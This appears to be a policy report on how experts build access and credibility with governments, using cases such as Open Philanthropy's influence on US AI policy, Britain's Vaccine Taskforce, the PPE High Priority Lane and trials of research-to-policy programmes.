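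The Blueprint came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office, where Matheny had been deputy director for national security and Alstott had been an assistant director. So the experts who worried about catastrophe and at least one of those who worried about discrimination had links to the same small office. Those links can't explain why officials would listen to one group more than the other.

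Outside the White House, the two sides had very different resources. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to Matsakis. In late September, a looser alliance that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League held a Capitol briefing on AI and civil rights that Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought her side was badly outmatched by a network she called "so organized" and "so homogenous".

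### Where each group's ideas appear in the order

RAND's influence is most visible in section 4, which takes up about eight of the order's 36 pages. In section 10, Biden told officials to set minimum practices for federal agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety. The section lists practices drawn from the Blueprint, which it mentions by name, and from a government guide to managing AI risks. They include consulting the public, checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency uses AI, and letting them ask a human to reconsider a decision.

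Section 7 of the order, on civil rights, similarly called for a report on AI in policing and sentencing, guidance on tenant-screening software, and a plan to help people appeal to a human if an automated system denied them public benefits. The order included these subjects even though critics had feared that attention to catastrophic risks would push them aside.

The civil rights provisions put fewer direct duties on private companies than section 4, in which Biden ordered companies to report on their largest models. They mostly told federal agencies how to behave or encouraged regulators to use powers they already had. The reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents unusual powers over industry for national defence. No comparable law would have let Biden impose new rules on landlords' software by order. This legal difference is a simpler explanation than the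 other possibility, that the people worried about catastrophe had more influence.

The companies' influence is harder to find, because their interests could have affected what officials left out. In section 11 of the order, Biden mentioned the companies' voluntary commitments and told the State Department to encourage other countries to support similar ones. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that such commitments had essentially set the agenda for regulation. Several departments also had to consult companies, academics and independent evaluators about dangerous capabilities.

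Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Defense Department to sign a contract within 120 days with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biological risks. The Academies have advised the government since the 19th century. They seem to have been chosen on institutional reputation alone, because the order names no individual scientist and the government didn't yet need to know who would write the study.

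Similar wording can't prove who influenced whom. Civil rights lawyers in the Justice Department might have written section 7 without consulting the Blueprint. The evidence for RAND is better than for most advisers because a RAND spokesperson confirmed that it had helped. The Blueprint is the clearest written source because the order cites it.

### The charge of capture

One of several complaints Raji and Venkatasubramanian made about Open Philanthropy's network was that it directed Congress to the wrong problems. Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought it could use up the little time legislators had for AI, saying "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention".

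Another complaint was about licensing, which Alstott, Matheny and some other experts with Open Philanthropy funding had supported. Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so the rules would protect those companies from new competitors. The likely winners included OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had close ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. One of its senior staff members sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. In September 2023 Matheny joined a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

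Others objected to the way the money reached Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects their funders have an interest in. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that using Horizon as an intermediary made it harder to see who backed the fellows, and he called for full disclosure.

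Open Philanthropy denied that it or its grantees were acting for profit. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not smaller ones. Moskovitz promised that any returns from his investment in Anthropic would go to philanthropy. RAND said its own rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions, and that it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts of interest.

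Whether Levine or Raji is right about competition depends on the rule. Levine's argument works well for the executive order, because the reporting threshold was above the computing used for any existing model and a start-up building something smaller had nothing to report. Raji's worry applies much more to the licensing proposals in the Senate than to the order, which contained no licensing. Under licensing, a company might have to wait for permission before it could begin, and a rich company can afford to wait longer.

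People in the network also sometimes disagreed with the companies tied to it. In June 2023 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Alstott promoted licensing, which would be an odd choice if he were working for Anthropic's benefit. But Altman supported licensing, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether its supporters wanted safety or protection from competitors.

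Wei and colleagues studied capture more systematically. They count industry influence as capture only if it results in a policy that goes against the public interest. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. Most were concerned that companies would get weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the outcome Raji described, in which companies use rules against their competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

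When asked how companies gained influence, interviewees most often named agenda-setting, or affecting which problems officials think about. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for advocacy such as private meetings and dinners, and no more than six for relationship networks. But these categories overlap, since people who know each other are more likely to have dinner together. One interviewee said that a particular executive had more voice in AI debates partly because of having "so many relationships".

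The study has two weaknesses as a defence of the network around Open Philanthropy. It dealt only with corporate influence, so the interviewees weren't judging what a wealthy foundation might do. It was also carried out at RAND, in the centre that Alstott directed, with money from RAND's donors. Although Wei and colleagues disclose their affiliations and the study's funding, and their conclusions are unflattering to industry, RAND was not an ideal place to study who had too much influence over AI policy.

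Whether "capture" is the right word depends partly on what Open Philanthropy is. Stretton spoke of the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", which treats the foundation as part of the industry. Open Philanthropy sees itself as a charity that wants to prevent disasters, and it says that many of its grantees don't share its concern about catastrophic risks. Its founders' investment in Anthropic made it harder to separate the foundation from the industry. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner.

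The network's supporters also replied, more practically, that the government needed help and took it where it could. Founders Pledge notes that fewer than 1% of people with new doctorates in AI go to work for the government, which pays much less than industry and hires slowly. Cruz, who would later attack RAND and the fellowships, had said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Zwetsloot argued that government offices needed their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists wouldn't overpower them. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI grew by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

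This reply explains why so many offices accepted fellows, but not why the fellows came from this network. A senator with no money for an AI specialist will probably accept a good one for free, and the donor chooses which specialists to fund. If a foundation concerned mainly with discrimination had spent $97 million on a think tank in Washington and then paid for a dozen fellows, senators might have heard more about biased hiring software and less about engineered viruses, even if the experts were entirely honest in both cases.

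Zwetsloot said he hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. The executive order took a step towards this for federal agencies by requiring officials to plan a "surge" in hiring AI specialists within 45 days, speed up recruitment and make more use of existing fellowship programmes. But a president can't hire staff for Congress, so senators who wanted an AI expert still had to find the money themselves or accept one paid by somebody else.

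## Can trust and access be built after a crisis has begun?

An airline pilot may meet her co-pilot an hour before they fly 200 people across an ocean. Unlike the official in the odds example, she doesn't wait two years to find out whether he is reliable. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) used the term "swift trust" for this kind of trust in temporary groups, whose members can't put off deciding whom to trust and must rely on whatever information they have.

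Members of such groups rely on roles and on reputations earned elsewhere instead of shared history. The pilot trusts her co-pilot because a regulator licensed him and an airline hired him. Her trust forms quickly, but it rests on years of training and testing by other people.

An official could trust an unfamiliar adviser because of the adviser's role, provided that role is hard to get. A health minister who meets the head of virology at a teaching hospital knows roughly what the virologist must have done to get the job. In 2023 nobody licensed experts on the dangers of advanced AI, so an official who met one learned much less from the title.

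### When swift trust holds

According to TheorizeIt (2019), a wiki on theories used in research, swift trust appears in temporary groups that have a clear shared goal and must coordinate closely to succeed. These conditions plausibly make it less risky to trust a stranger. A short project limits the harm a stranger can do, close coordination exposes their mistakes early, and a shared goal leaves them little reason to lie.

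Advice on regulation often fails the last of these tests, so swift trust should be more common in a flood or an epidemic.

Trust that forms quickly can also break easily. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* reports case studies of teams whose members lived in different countries and could work together only by computer. Some teams seemed to develop swift trust, but it was "very fragile and temporal". *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* offers a possible reason, arguing that trust formed before people have dealt with each other comes from a different process than trust based on experience. If so, an adviser who gets a hearing because of her job title still has to earn the slower kind of trust afterwards.

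### What governments already had when COVID-19 arrived

People who think trust must exist before a crisis often cite the pandemic. At the 2021 conference where Craig heard about trust built in "peacetime", a delegate from a country without strong advisory systems said the early months were so difficult that "the scientific voice was not audible".

The OECD's *Mobilising science in times of crisis* (2023) similarly describes a scientific response that depended heavily on what already existed. Its best evidence is that geneticists, who had invested in sharing data before the pandemic, could build on this rapidly, while clinical researchers and social scientists, who had shared less, were generally ill-prepared. These fields all faced the same emergency, which makes comparing them more useful than most testimony. But the geneticists had common standards and databases as well as trusted relationships,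 so we can't tell how much the relationships contributed.

Existing arrangements also had gaps. Early in the pandemic, the OECD's *Providing science advice to policy makers during COVID‑19* advised countries to build their scientific advice systems on existing institutions. Two years later, participants at a workshop described in the OECD's *Scientific advice in crises* (2022) said that these institutions had concentrated on medicine and public health. Many governments had to add groups on the social and economic effects, often late, and these groups tended to be less visible than the medical ones. A government that consulted only its existing advisers would have heard much less about problems such as domestic violence during lockdowns than about hospital beds.

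### How Britain's Vaccine Taskforce found its chair

The British government assembled its Vaccine Taskforce in weeks, which looks like strong evidence that trust can be built quickly. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, set up the first version in the business department in March 2020. Its civil servants knew little about the pharmaceutical industry and had no close relationships with vaccine companies, according to Kate Bingham's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

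Bingham was a biotech investor who had never worked with government. On 5 May the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked her on Boris Johnson's behalf to chair a new version of the taskforce, led by industry experts. She accepted the next day, and the group first met on 11 May. By the end of her six-month term, more than 150 people were working for it. Britain began vaccinating in December, before any other European country.

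However, Bingham had known Vallance since 2006, when he ran research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Her firm had helped create two neuroscience companies from GlaxoSmithKline's assets, and Vallance was a founding member of the scientific advisory board of a dementia fund she had worked on.

Bingham also had ties to Johnson. They had been at university together, and her mother's first cousin is married to his sister, although she said she wouldn't call the relationship very close. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Conservative MP and a Treasury minister.

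Bingham doesn't know exactly how the government chose her. In April a civil servant, Alex Jones, had proposed her for the taskforce's advisory board, and Vallance had approved it. She understands that officials then considered a broad list of possible chairs, without an open competition, and she believes Johnson largely made the decision. Civil Service World's *BEIS defends vaccine task force chair who named targets for government investment* reported that Alistair Graham, a former chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, accused ministers of "looking after their friends". Critics also objected that she had no experience with vaccines.

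Vallance was probably better placed than Johnson to judge her ability. He knew from working with her that she could create drug companies and build teams to run them. Johnson would have learned little about whether she could buy vaccines from his memories of her as a student.

It was partly luck that Vallance was there to vouch for her. A government statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry says developing vaccines was outside his job, and that he got involved largely because of his background in medicine and industry. The next chief scientific adviser may be a physicist without that background.

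### Hiring people who already have the ties

Bingham also recruited people she knew. Clive Dix, who had run drug companies, offered to help on 6 May. In his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, he said that they had known each other for over 15 years and that she had backed him to lead two biotech companies. The UK government announced him as her deputy on 4 June. Dix then looked for specialists with their own connections in the industry.

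Before Bingham arrived, the civil servants had hired a management consultancy to survey the available vaccines and recommend some. She gave the work to Dix's team instead, because the consultancy had no specialists in developing vaccines and lacked the relationships the job required.

Bingham blamed successive governments for failing to maintain ties with vaccine companies, and thought this was why the taskforce had to start at such short notice. But the government made up for much of that neglect by hiring, within a few weeks, a small number of people who had spent decades forming relationships with the industry. A ministry may therefore not need its own contacts at every company that could one day matter, as long as it can find and quickly hire someone who has them.

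The taskforce also fits the conditions for swift trust unusually well. Bingham's term was six months, the goal was clear, and the leadership met at 8 a.m. three days a week. Its 11 members included industry experts whom Bingham chose and officials whom its director general, Nick Elliott, brought in. A few had worked together before, but there is no sign that most of the industry experts knew the officials. They worked mostly by video because of the lockdown and still cooperated well enough to finish the job, so distance alone doesn't seem to ruin this kind of trust.

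Relations were worse between some officials who already had to work together. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing on 21 January 2025, Bingham described "open warfare" between the business and health departments over treatments for the disease. She had insisted on reporting directly to Johnson because she expected ministers and officials to interfere.

The government didn't have to trust Bingham completely. Ministers kept control of large spending decisions, and officials examined her investments before confirming her appointment. She left several boards, and her firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in companies making COVID-19 vaccines while she was in the post. One publicly listed fund went further and stopped trading vaccine shares until a year after she left, at some cost to its investors. These checks gave officials some protection against dishonesty that would otherwise have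 had to come from knowing her for a long time. Her lack of vaccine investments was part of what critics meant by inexperience, but it probably also made her easier to clear.

In June, Bingham asked Sir Richard Sykes, a former head of the drug company Glaxo Wellcome, to review her strategy, as he recalls in the UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* (2020). A new body can gain credibility this way from someone with an established reputation, though Sykes was not a detached judge of the industry he came from.

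In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, credits the success of the vaccines to decades of research and existing networks as well as to the temporary taskforces. She doesn't try to say whether the earlier work or the taskforces contributed more, and one successful programme is probably too little evidence to settle it. She recommends a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts and wants future plans to include the rapid creation of taskforces.

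### The High Priority Lane

The government used personal connections much less successfully when it bought masks, gowns and other protective equipment in the same months. Thousands of people offered to supply it, and officials set up a High Priority Lane for the offers they thought most credible. In practice the lane tended to favour suppliers with a connection to government, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026).

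Firms referred through the lane were 13 times more likely to win a contract, according to the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition (2026), a group of campaigning organisations. Some of that difference could be deserved if the lane attracted better suppliers. But Hallett called the lane "inherently biased towards those with connections to the UK government" (quoted in STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*).

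The government wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion it spent on protective equipment, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). That figure covers all purchases, not only those made through the lane. The inquiry found no cronyism or corruption in the final decisions on contracts. Hallett attributes the lane to a lack of preparation and wants tested buying systems in place before the next pandemic.

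The referrals probably worked worse than Vallance's recommendation of Bingham because the people making them knew less about what they were recommending. Vallance understood vaccines and Bingham's work. A politician who passes on an acquaintance's offer to supply gowns may know the acquaintance without knowing whether the gowns are waterproof. The inquiry also found that British embassies and trade missions successfully used their contacts abroad to find suppliers. Finding local businesses is a normal part of their work, so they were presumably better at judging offers.

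### Cold emails to Congress

The crisis over AI in 2023 was a milder test of whether outsiders could build trust and access. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss Akash's attempt to introduce himself to Congress in May and June of that year. Akash worked at the Center for AI Safety and had done little policy work beyond some student politics and journalism. He had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in those two months.

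He got many of his meetings by sending a mass email to staffers who worked on technology policy. The email briefly introduced him and the Center and mentioned that he was working on a response to a government consultation on AI. He doesn't say how many people ignored it, but the number who answered impressed him. Staffers told him they had been desperate to learn about AI but had no time. He doubted he could have had so many meetings on any other subject.

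Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. The constituents in the CREDO Action experiment also mostly met junior staff.

He ended up with about four staffers who cared a lot about the risk of extinction and were well placed to help with legislation, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. Some staffers also sent him their offices' drafts, and others introduced him to two members of Congress. People don't usually share unfinished work with someone they distrust, so he probably gained some credibility with a few of them, as well as access.

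Akash admits that success was hard to judge because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors. A more cynical commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had tried similar work in 2018, wrote that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Both thought the relationships Akash had started were worth more than the ideas he had explained.

Once the Center had published its statement on the risk of extinction, he began to mention it in meetings, and the reputations of its well-known signatories gave him some help. Many staffers also asked whether he had a draft bill. He had none, and he concluded that people take a visitor more seriously if he brings one. A busy staffer can judge a finished draft without first having to assess the person who brought it.

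The new contacts were useful to others too. Akash introduced several of the staffers to the founder of the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, an interview with two of the group's staff, reports that they had met more than 50 congressional staffers and were drafting a model bill.

Akash's success depended on timing. In the spring of 2023, many offices had questions about AI and few people to ask. Someone who sent the same email today would face far more competition from lobbyists. Newcomers may therefore find it easiest to gain access early in a surge of attention, before officials have chosen their regular advisers.

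### How quickly the Frontier AI Taskforce hired

On 30 October 2023, 19 weeks after Ian Hogarth became its chair, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it had tripled the capacity of its research team, which now had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI research. It had also formed partnerships with 11 organisations working on subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI.

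Combined years of experience are a poor measure of a team's size, because a total of 150 could mean 15 people with ten years each or 50 people with three. Still, the taskforce had clearly recruited a good deal of expertise, since the technology department had only one frontier AI researcher in June.

Like Bingham, Hogarth gave the government quick access to industry contacts it didn't have. He had no recorded tie to the government, so he is a better example than Bingham of a stranger whom ministers trusted with an important job.

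Once researchers joined the taskforce, officials also had more reason to trust them, because the researchers worked for the state and were preparing for the same summit as the officials. The researchers were due to present their work there on the first day. An outside expert seeking the same influence would have had to persuade officials that he was on their side.

### What can replace a prior tie

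An expert who knows nobody in government when a crisis begins still has several ways in.

| Substitute | Does it bring access? | Does it bring credibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Fame in the field | Usually | Yes for competence, much less for honesty |
| Control of the technology | Yes, while officials need it | Some for technical knowledge, little for honesty |
| Introduction by a broker | Yes | Yes, if officials trust the broker and the broker can judge the expert |
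| Open selection | Only to those selected | Some |

Fame works fastest because officials can find a famous scientist, such as Geoffrey Hinton, without help. But officials may trust famous people on questions those people aren't experts in. Bingham complained that too many scientists and doctors had appeared in the media in March and April 2020 and raised false hopes of a vaccine. People in the industry told her that even a vaccine candidate in clinical trials had only about a 15% chance of working. She thought some people in government hadn't understood how poor the odds were.

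People who control a technology that governments need can get a hearing without being liked or believed, as vaccine manufacturers did in 2020 and the heads of AI companies did in 2023. These companies understood their products but had a commercial reason to describe them favourably. Officials can reduce this problem by testing the products themselves.

A broker can give an expert both access and credibility in a single phone call, and for most experts this is probably the best substitute for having their own ties to policymakers. The broker must already have such ties, so an expert with no contacts in government may benefit from being known and respected by colleagues who have them.

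Open selection is the only one of these that doesn't require the expert to be famous, powerful or well connected. In 2023 the United Nations put out an open call for nominations to its new advisory body on AI, so it could consider experts whom no UN official had met. A place on such a body brings formal access, and being chosen in a competition is some evidence of competence. But selectors may still prefer names they recognise, and members still have to show the officials they advise that their judgement is good.

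Participants at the OECD's 2022 workshop thought clear criteria and an open process for choosing advisers could help make the advisers legitimate. Legitimacy in this sense is mainly about whether the public accepts advisers, which is different from whether a minister believes them, but the two can affect each other. Bingham might have faced fewer accusations of favouritism if she had won an open competition.

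A competition takes time, though. The UN called for nominations in August 2023 and announced the members in late October. If the British government had spent as long choosing a chair for the Vaccine Taskforce, Bingham would have started in July instead of May. A government could avoid most of this delay by holding the competition before a crisis and keeping a list of the people it selected, like the panels of on-call academics suggested for urgent policy work.

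## How do experts and institutions gain credibility with officials?

An official may agree to meet an expert and still not believe her. Most advice on winning officials' trust comes from people describing what worked for them, but two randomised trials led by researchers at Pennsylvania State University compared offices that got help from researchers with similar offices that didn't.

### A trial in the US Congress

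In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, and they reported the results in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021).

1. A trained member of the programme's staff meets a congressional office and asks about its goals and the evidence it needs.
2. The programme gathers researchers who know the subject. It trains them in how Congress works, how to explain research and what the lobbying rules allow.
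3. It matches a team of these researchers to the office and runs a meeting between them.
4. The office asks for whatever would help, such as a fact sheet, a speaker, testimony at a hearing or comments on a draft bill.
5. The researchers respond, with continuing support from the staff. Ideally, the office later calls them without being prompted.

The trial dealt with child and family policy. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 offices to the programme or to a control group that was offered publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to a standard training course on working with policymakers.

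Over the following six months, 23% more of the offices in the programme introduced a child or family bill containing research language, such as a reference to a study. If the groups were equal in size, about 72% of programme offices did so, against 58% of the others, or 77% against 54% if the 23% is a difference in percentage points. The groups hadn't differed in the six months before the trial. Staff in the programme also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for deciding on a specific policy or defending a position already taken.

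The control offices also had research available, so the difference probably came from the people who explained it and fitted it to each office's work. Many of those people were presumably strangers to the offices at first, since the programme's staff had emailed to ask for a meeting. This is good evidence that a broker can usefully connect experts and officials within about six months.

However, the trial didn't measure credibility directly, and a staffer might cite a study in a bill without trusting the researcher who sent it. The trial also tested the whole programme at once, so it doesn't show whether the meetings, the training or the quick answers mattered most.

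It also doesn't show that the programme improved policy, since a bad bill can cite research too. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* reports that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times more likely to become law if they cited scientific evidence. But a serious sponsor is probably more likely both to look up the research and to work to win votes. The offices also had months to get to know the researchers, which they wouldn't have in a crisis.

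The researchers who received only the standard course did less policy work at the end of the trial than at the start, while those in the programme maintained theirs. Training researchers to talk to officials apparently does little good unless someone also arranges the conversations.

### Emails during the pandemic

In the second trial, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*) studied state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over about a year, they sent 3,034 legislators up to 75 emails each and sent nothing to another 1,016. Each email came from a named researcher, linked to a short fact sheet on a subject such as mask wearing or substance abuse, and offered to answer questions.

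The legislators who got the emails published 24% more social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and used research language. This was an estimated 789 extra posts over 16 months, or about one for every four legislators. Software counted phrases such as "data shows", and nobody checked whether the posts were accurate. Posts about producing or sharing new research fell by 69%, based on the ratio of 0.31 in the paper's results, although the paper's abstract gives 31%.

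Each mailing led on average to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting. At that rate, 75 mailings would produce only about 150 exchanges, or one for every 20 legislators. Akash's 2023 mass email to congressional staff seems to have done much better, perhaps because he asked for a meeting instead of offering to answer questions.

This trial is weaker evidence than the first that personal contact matters. Its control group received nothing, so regular fact sheets from an anonymous office might have worked just as well.

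### Small requests and short briefs

Both programmes relied on researchers doing small, useful things for people who hadn't asked for a relationship. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that in a pilot of the congressional programme, ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, policy analysis and other help. That is about eight per office, the same number of correct answers that the official in the earlier odds example needed before he would act on unchecked advice. Small requests can build credibility faster because they come more often than large ones. But a staffer can tell whether a brief arrived on time much more easily than whether it was right, so prompt answers may at first earn an expert a reputation mainly for responding on time.

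Officials seem to remember which researchers did good work for them. Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) interviewed 26 Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers about how they chose public health researchers for *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*. One said that if a researcher's past work had been timely, accurate and professional, "you'll tend to go back". The team found most interviewees through influential researchers who had worked with them, so the interviewees were probably keener on research than most officials.

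Short briefs have some support as well. Scott and colleagues cite earlier research in which most state policymakers said they were more likely to skim a full report than to read it. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) describes four quick trials in which researchers emailed legislators and staff fact sheets on subjects including police violence and COVID-19. Engagement most often rose when the subject line included the legislator's name or district, or when the researchers chose recipients by committee. The trials measured whether people engaged with the emails, which is necessary for believing them but far from enough.

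The case for balance rests on lawmakers telling researchers that unbiased evidence is hard to find and that they trust university research more than work from advocacy groups and think tanks. Scott and colleagues also cite an experiment in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it. That effect is larger than the main result of either trial, though the information in the briefing may explain it as much as the neutrality does.

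### Fellowships and secondments

A fellow who works inside an office can deal with small requests all day. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten technologists whom the TechCongress fellowship had placed in Congress and seven of their supervisors. Many of the technologists had arrived knowing little about policy, but fellows could take on significant work within their first two months. One fellow thought he had probably created more work for his colleagues at first, because they had to fix what he did, but he later became "a guy they can trust".

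The offices found fellows especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, because the fellows could tell whether a technical claim was nonsense. A fellow who has earned an office's trust can therefore affect how credible it finds outsiders. Two senators' offices hired their fellows permanently, which is better evidence of trust than praise in an interview. But Shorr worked with the programme's founder and didn't set out to evaluate the programme.

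The British evidence has similar limits. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, funded 18-month policy fellowships for 47 academics from 2023, including a year in a government department or a centre for evidence on public services. In *Stepping Up*, Morris and Tofts (2025) evaluated the scheme using focus groups with 32 fellows and 21 members of their host teams. Morris and Tofts call relationships the scheme's greatest strength. One host said that academics outside the team had a less mature understanding of the organisation's aims. Fellows found that their status helped them gain access, because officials knew the programme had vetted them.

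The evaluation had no comparison group, and both evaluators work at University College London, where Tofts coordinates policy fellowships. They suggest that future studies follow fellows for up to ten years and compare them with unsuccessful applicants who scored about as well. That would be a much better test, particularly if the researchers also recorded whom officials called for advice.

Some fellows' contacts also did not last. One from the first cohort, in 2021, stayed in touch with the host team for about six months, by which time almost everyone there had changed jobs. Another lost access to the staff directory when their security clearance expired, and had to rely on the five people they still knew in the department.

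Such placements are expensive. *Building bridges between research and policy*, by Benson-Egglenton and Flinders, reports that the first cohort cost £2.5 million for 24 researchers, or about £104,000 each. Schemes that send officials to universities cost far less. *Policy to research policy fellowship programmes*, by Buckley and Oliver (2024), looked at 24 of these in Britain, Europe and North America and estimated a cost of about £5,000 per official. In some, the official spends about five days meeting researchers and then stays affiliated with the university for up to two years.

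A funder could introduce about 20 officials to a university for the cost of placing one academic in a ministry. A week of meetings may be enough for an official to learn whom to call, but it isn't equivalent to a placement because it gives the official little chance to see how anyone's advice turns out. Buckley and Oliver obtained evaluations from only five of the 24 programmes and concluded that robust evidence is lacking. One participant at a 2025 workshop on the subject said it was "easy to count the cost, but hard to show the value", according to a report by UPEN, a British network of universities that work with policymakers.

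Funders haven't waited for better evidence before offering more fellowships. UKRI's 2026 call offers another 50 with 26 host organisations, according to ADR UK's *Funding opportunities from UKRI* (2026).

### Seminars and the Ministry of Justice

Seminars are a cheaper way for officials to notice an expert. The Ministry of Justice set up an Evidence and Partnership Hub in 2020 to connect its officials with academics. The Ministry of Justice's *MOJ Areas of Research Interest Knowledge Exchange Impact 2020-2025* gives these figures for its first five years:

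| Activity | Total |
|---|---|
| Members of its academic network | more than 400 |
| Online seminars | 43 |
| Academics seconded to the ministry | 28 |
| Outside events attended | more than 50 |
| Research funding unlocked | £3.5 million |

McAlary and colleagues, who present the hub as an example for other departments, report that the seminars attracted more than 100 people a month. A researcher who speaks at one can reach more officials in an hour than she could meet individually in several months. The audience also sees how well she answers questions, which a published paper wouldn't show.

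These numbers count activities and are weak evidence of their effects. The hub doesn't report how many officials later called a speaker, or whether the speaker's advice changed anything. Seminars may help experts get noticed, since a third of the civil servants in the Australian study said they looked for new researchers at conferences and forums. But more than four-fifths found them mainly through their networks, especially through colleagues in government. The biggest benefit of a good seminar may therefore come much later, when someone in the audience recommends the speaker to a colleague.

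### Is being right rewarded?

An AI expert could also try to earn credibility by publishing forecasts and being proved right. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) were the least accurate. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

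An official who picked advisers by their general forecasting record would have been badly prepared for how fast AI advanced. The heads of AI companies would have been better guides, but they had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress whatever they believed, so their accuracy is little evidence of honesty.

A long list of correct forecasts about AI can also be less impressive than it looks. Revenue, test scores and coding ability all depend heavily on how fast the models improve, so someone who assumed rapid progress would have done well on all of them. In the earlier odds example, eight independent correct answers raised the official's confidence in an adviser from 50% to 96%. If all eight depended on a single fact, they should count as roughly one correct answer and raise confidence only to 60%.

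Todd published his own misses too. He was more bullish on AI than most, but still predicted that it would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. An expert who volunteers an error like that gives officials some evidence of honesty, which correct forecasts alone can't provide.

It is less clear that officials notice any of this. Six of the eight politicians and advisers in the Australian study relied on media profile to identify experts, and one said it was "worth more than 10 pages of publications". Civil servants gave more weight to a researcher's body of work and to their own experience of working with them. But nobody described a formal procedure for finding researchers, and without one it seems unlikely that many departments track which researchers were right.

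Being right therefore probably adds most to an expert's credibility when the official who received the advice sees it come true, or hears about it from a colleague. A forecasting record on a website may have little effect until someone the official trusts points to it. The Australian interviews are more than a decade old and concern public health, so officials working on AI could be more interested in forecasts, though they would still need time to look them up.

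### From a trusted person to a trusted institution

The credibility and relationships an adviser builds in these ways are at first her own. One of the 2021 British fellows said that the links between government and university had "primarily been personal connections" among a few people. If an institute wants officials to keep trusting its work after its best-known expert leaves, it has to give them reasons that don't depend on her.

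Publishing its methods helps an institute gain credibility because officials can ask another expert to check its conclusions, and a new employee can produce the next report in the same way. The congressional programme followed a written manual, which helped collaborators in Texas repeat it on a smaller scale with about 20 state legislators. But Crowley and colleagues warn that the approach may be out of reach for groups that haven't already built relationships.

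Naming a successor can help an adviser pass on relationships with officials. An adviser who plans to leave in a year could start bringing a colleague to meetings now, so that the official has seen the colleague's work before he needs it. Similarly, the evaluation of the 2021 fellowships recommended that each fellow have two government contacts in case one moved on.

Funding rules address doubts about an institute's honesty more than its competence. An institute can name its donors publicly, limit the share of its income from any one donor, and deny donors a say in its conclusions, as RAND says it does. All the Australian interviewees valued researchers' independence, and one wanted advice that could "also be perceived as independent". To meet that need fully, an institute would have to publish its funding rules as well as follow them.

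An institute can also refuse some commissions, for example when a client insists on approving the findings. Giving up the fee can show officials that the institute values its reputation more than the money. However, Sobel's model of the patient enemy suggests that officials shouldn't treat small refusals as strong evidence of honesty. A dishonest institute might turn down a £20,000 contract to protect its chance of influencing a billion-pound decision.

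Neither trial tested any of these practices. The closest support comes from *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, whose participants unanimously rated setting up and expanding independent research agencies as the most effective and feasible way to improve the use of evidence. One such agency is the California Health Benefits Review Program, which analyses health insurance bills for the state legislature. These are opinions about what would work, but they come from the people whose trust an institute needs.

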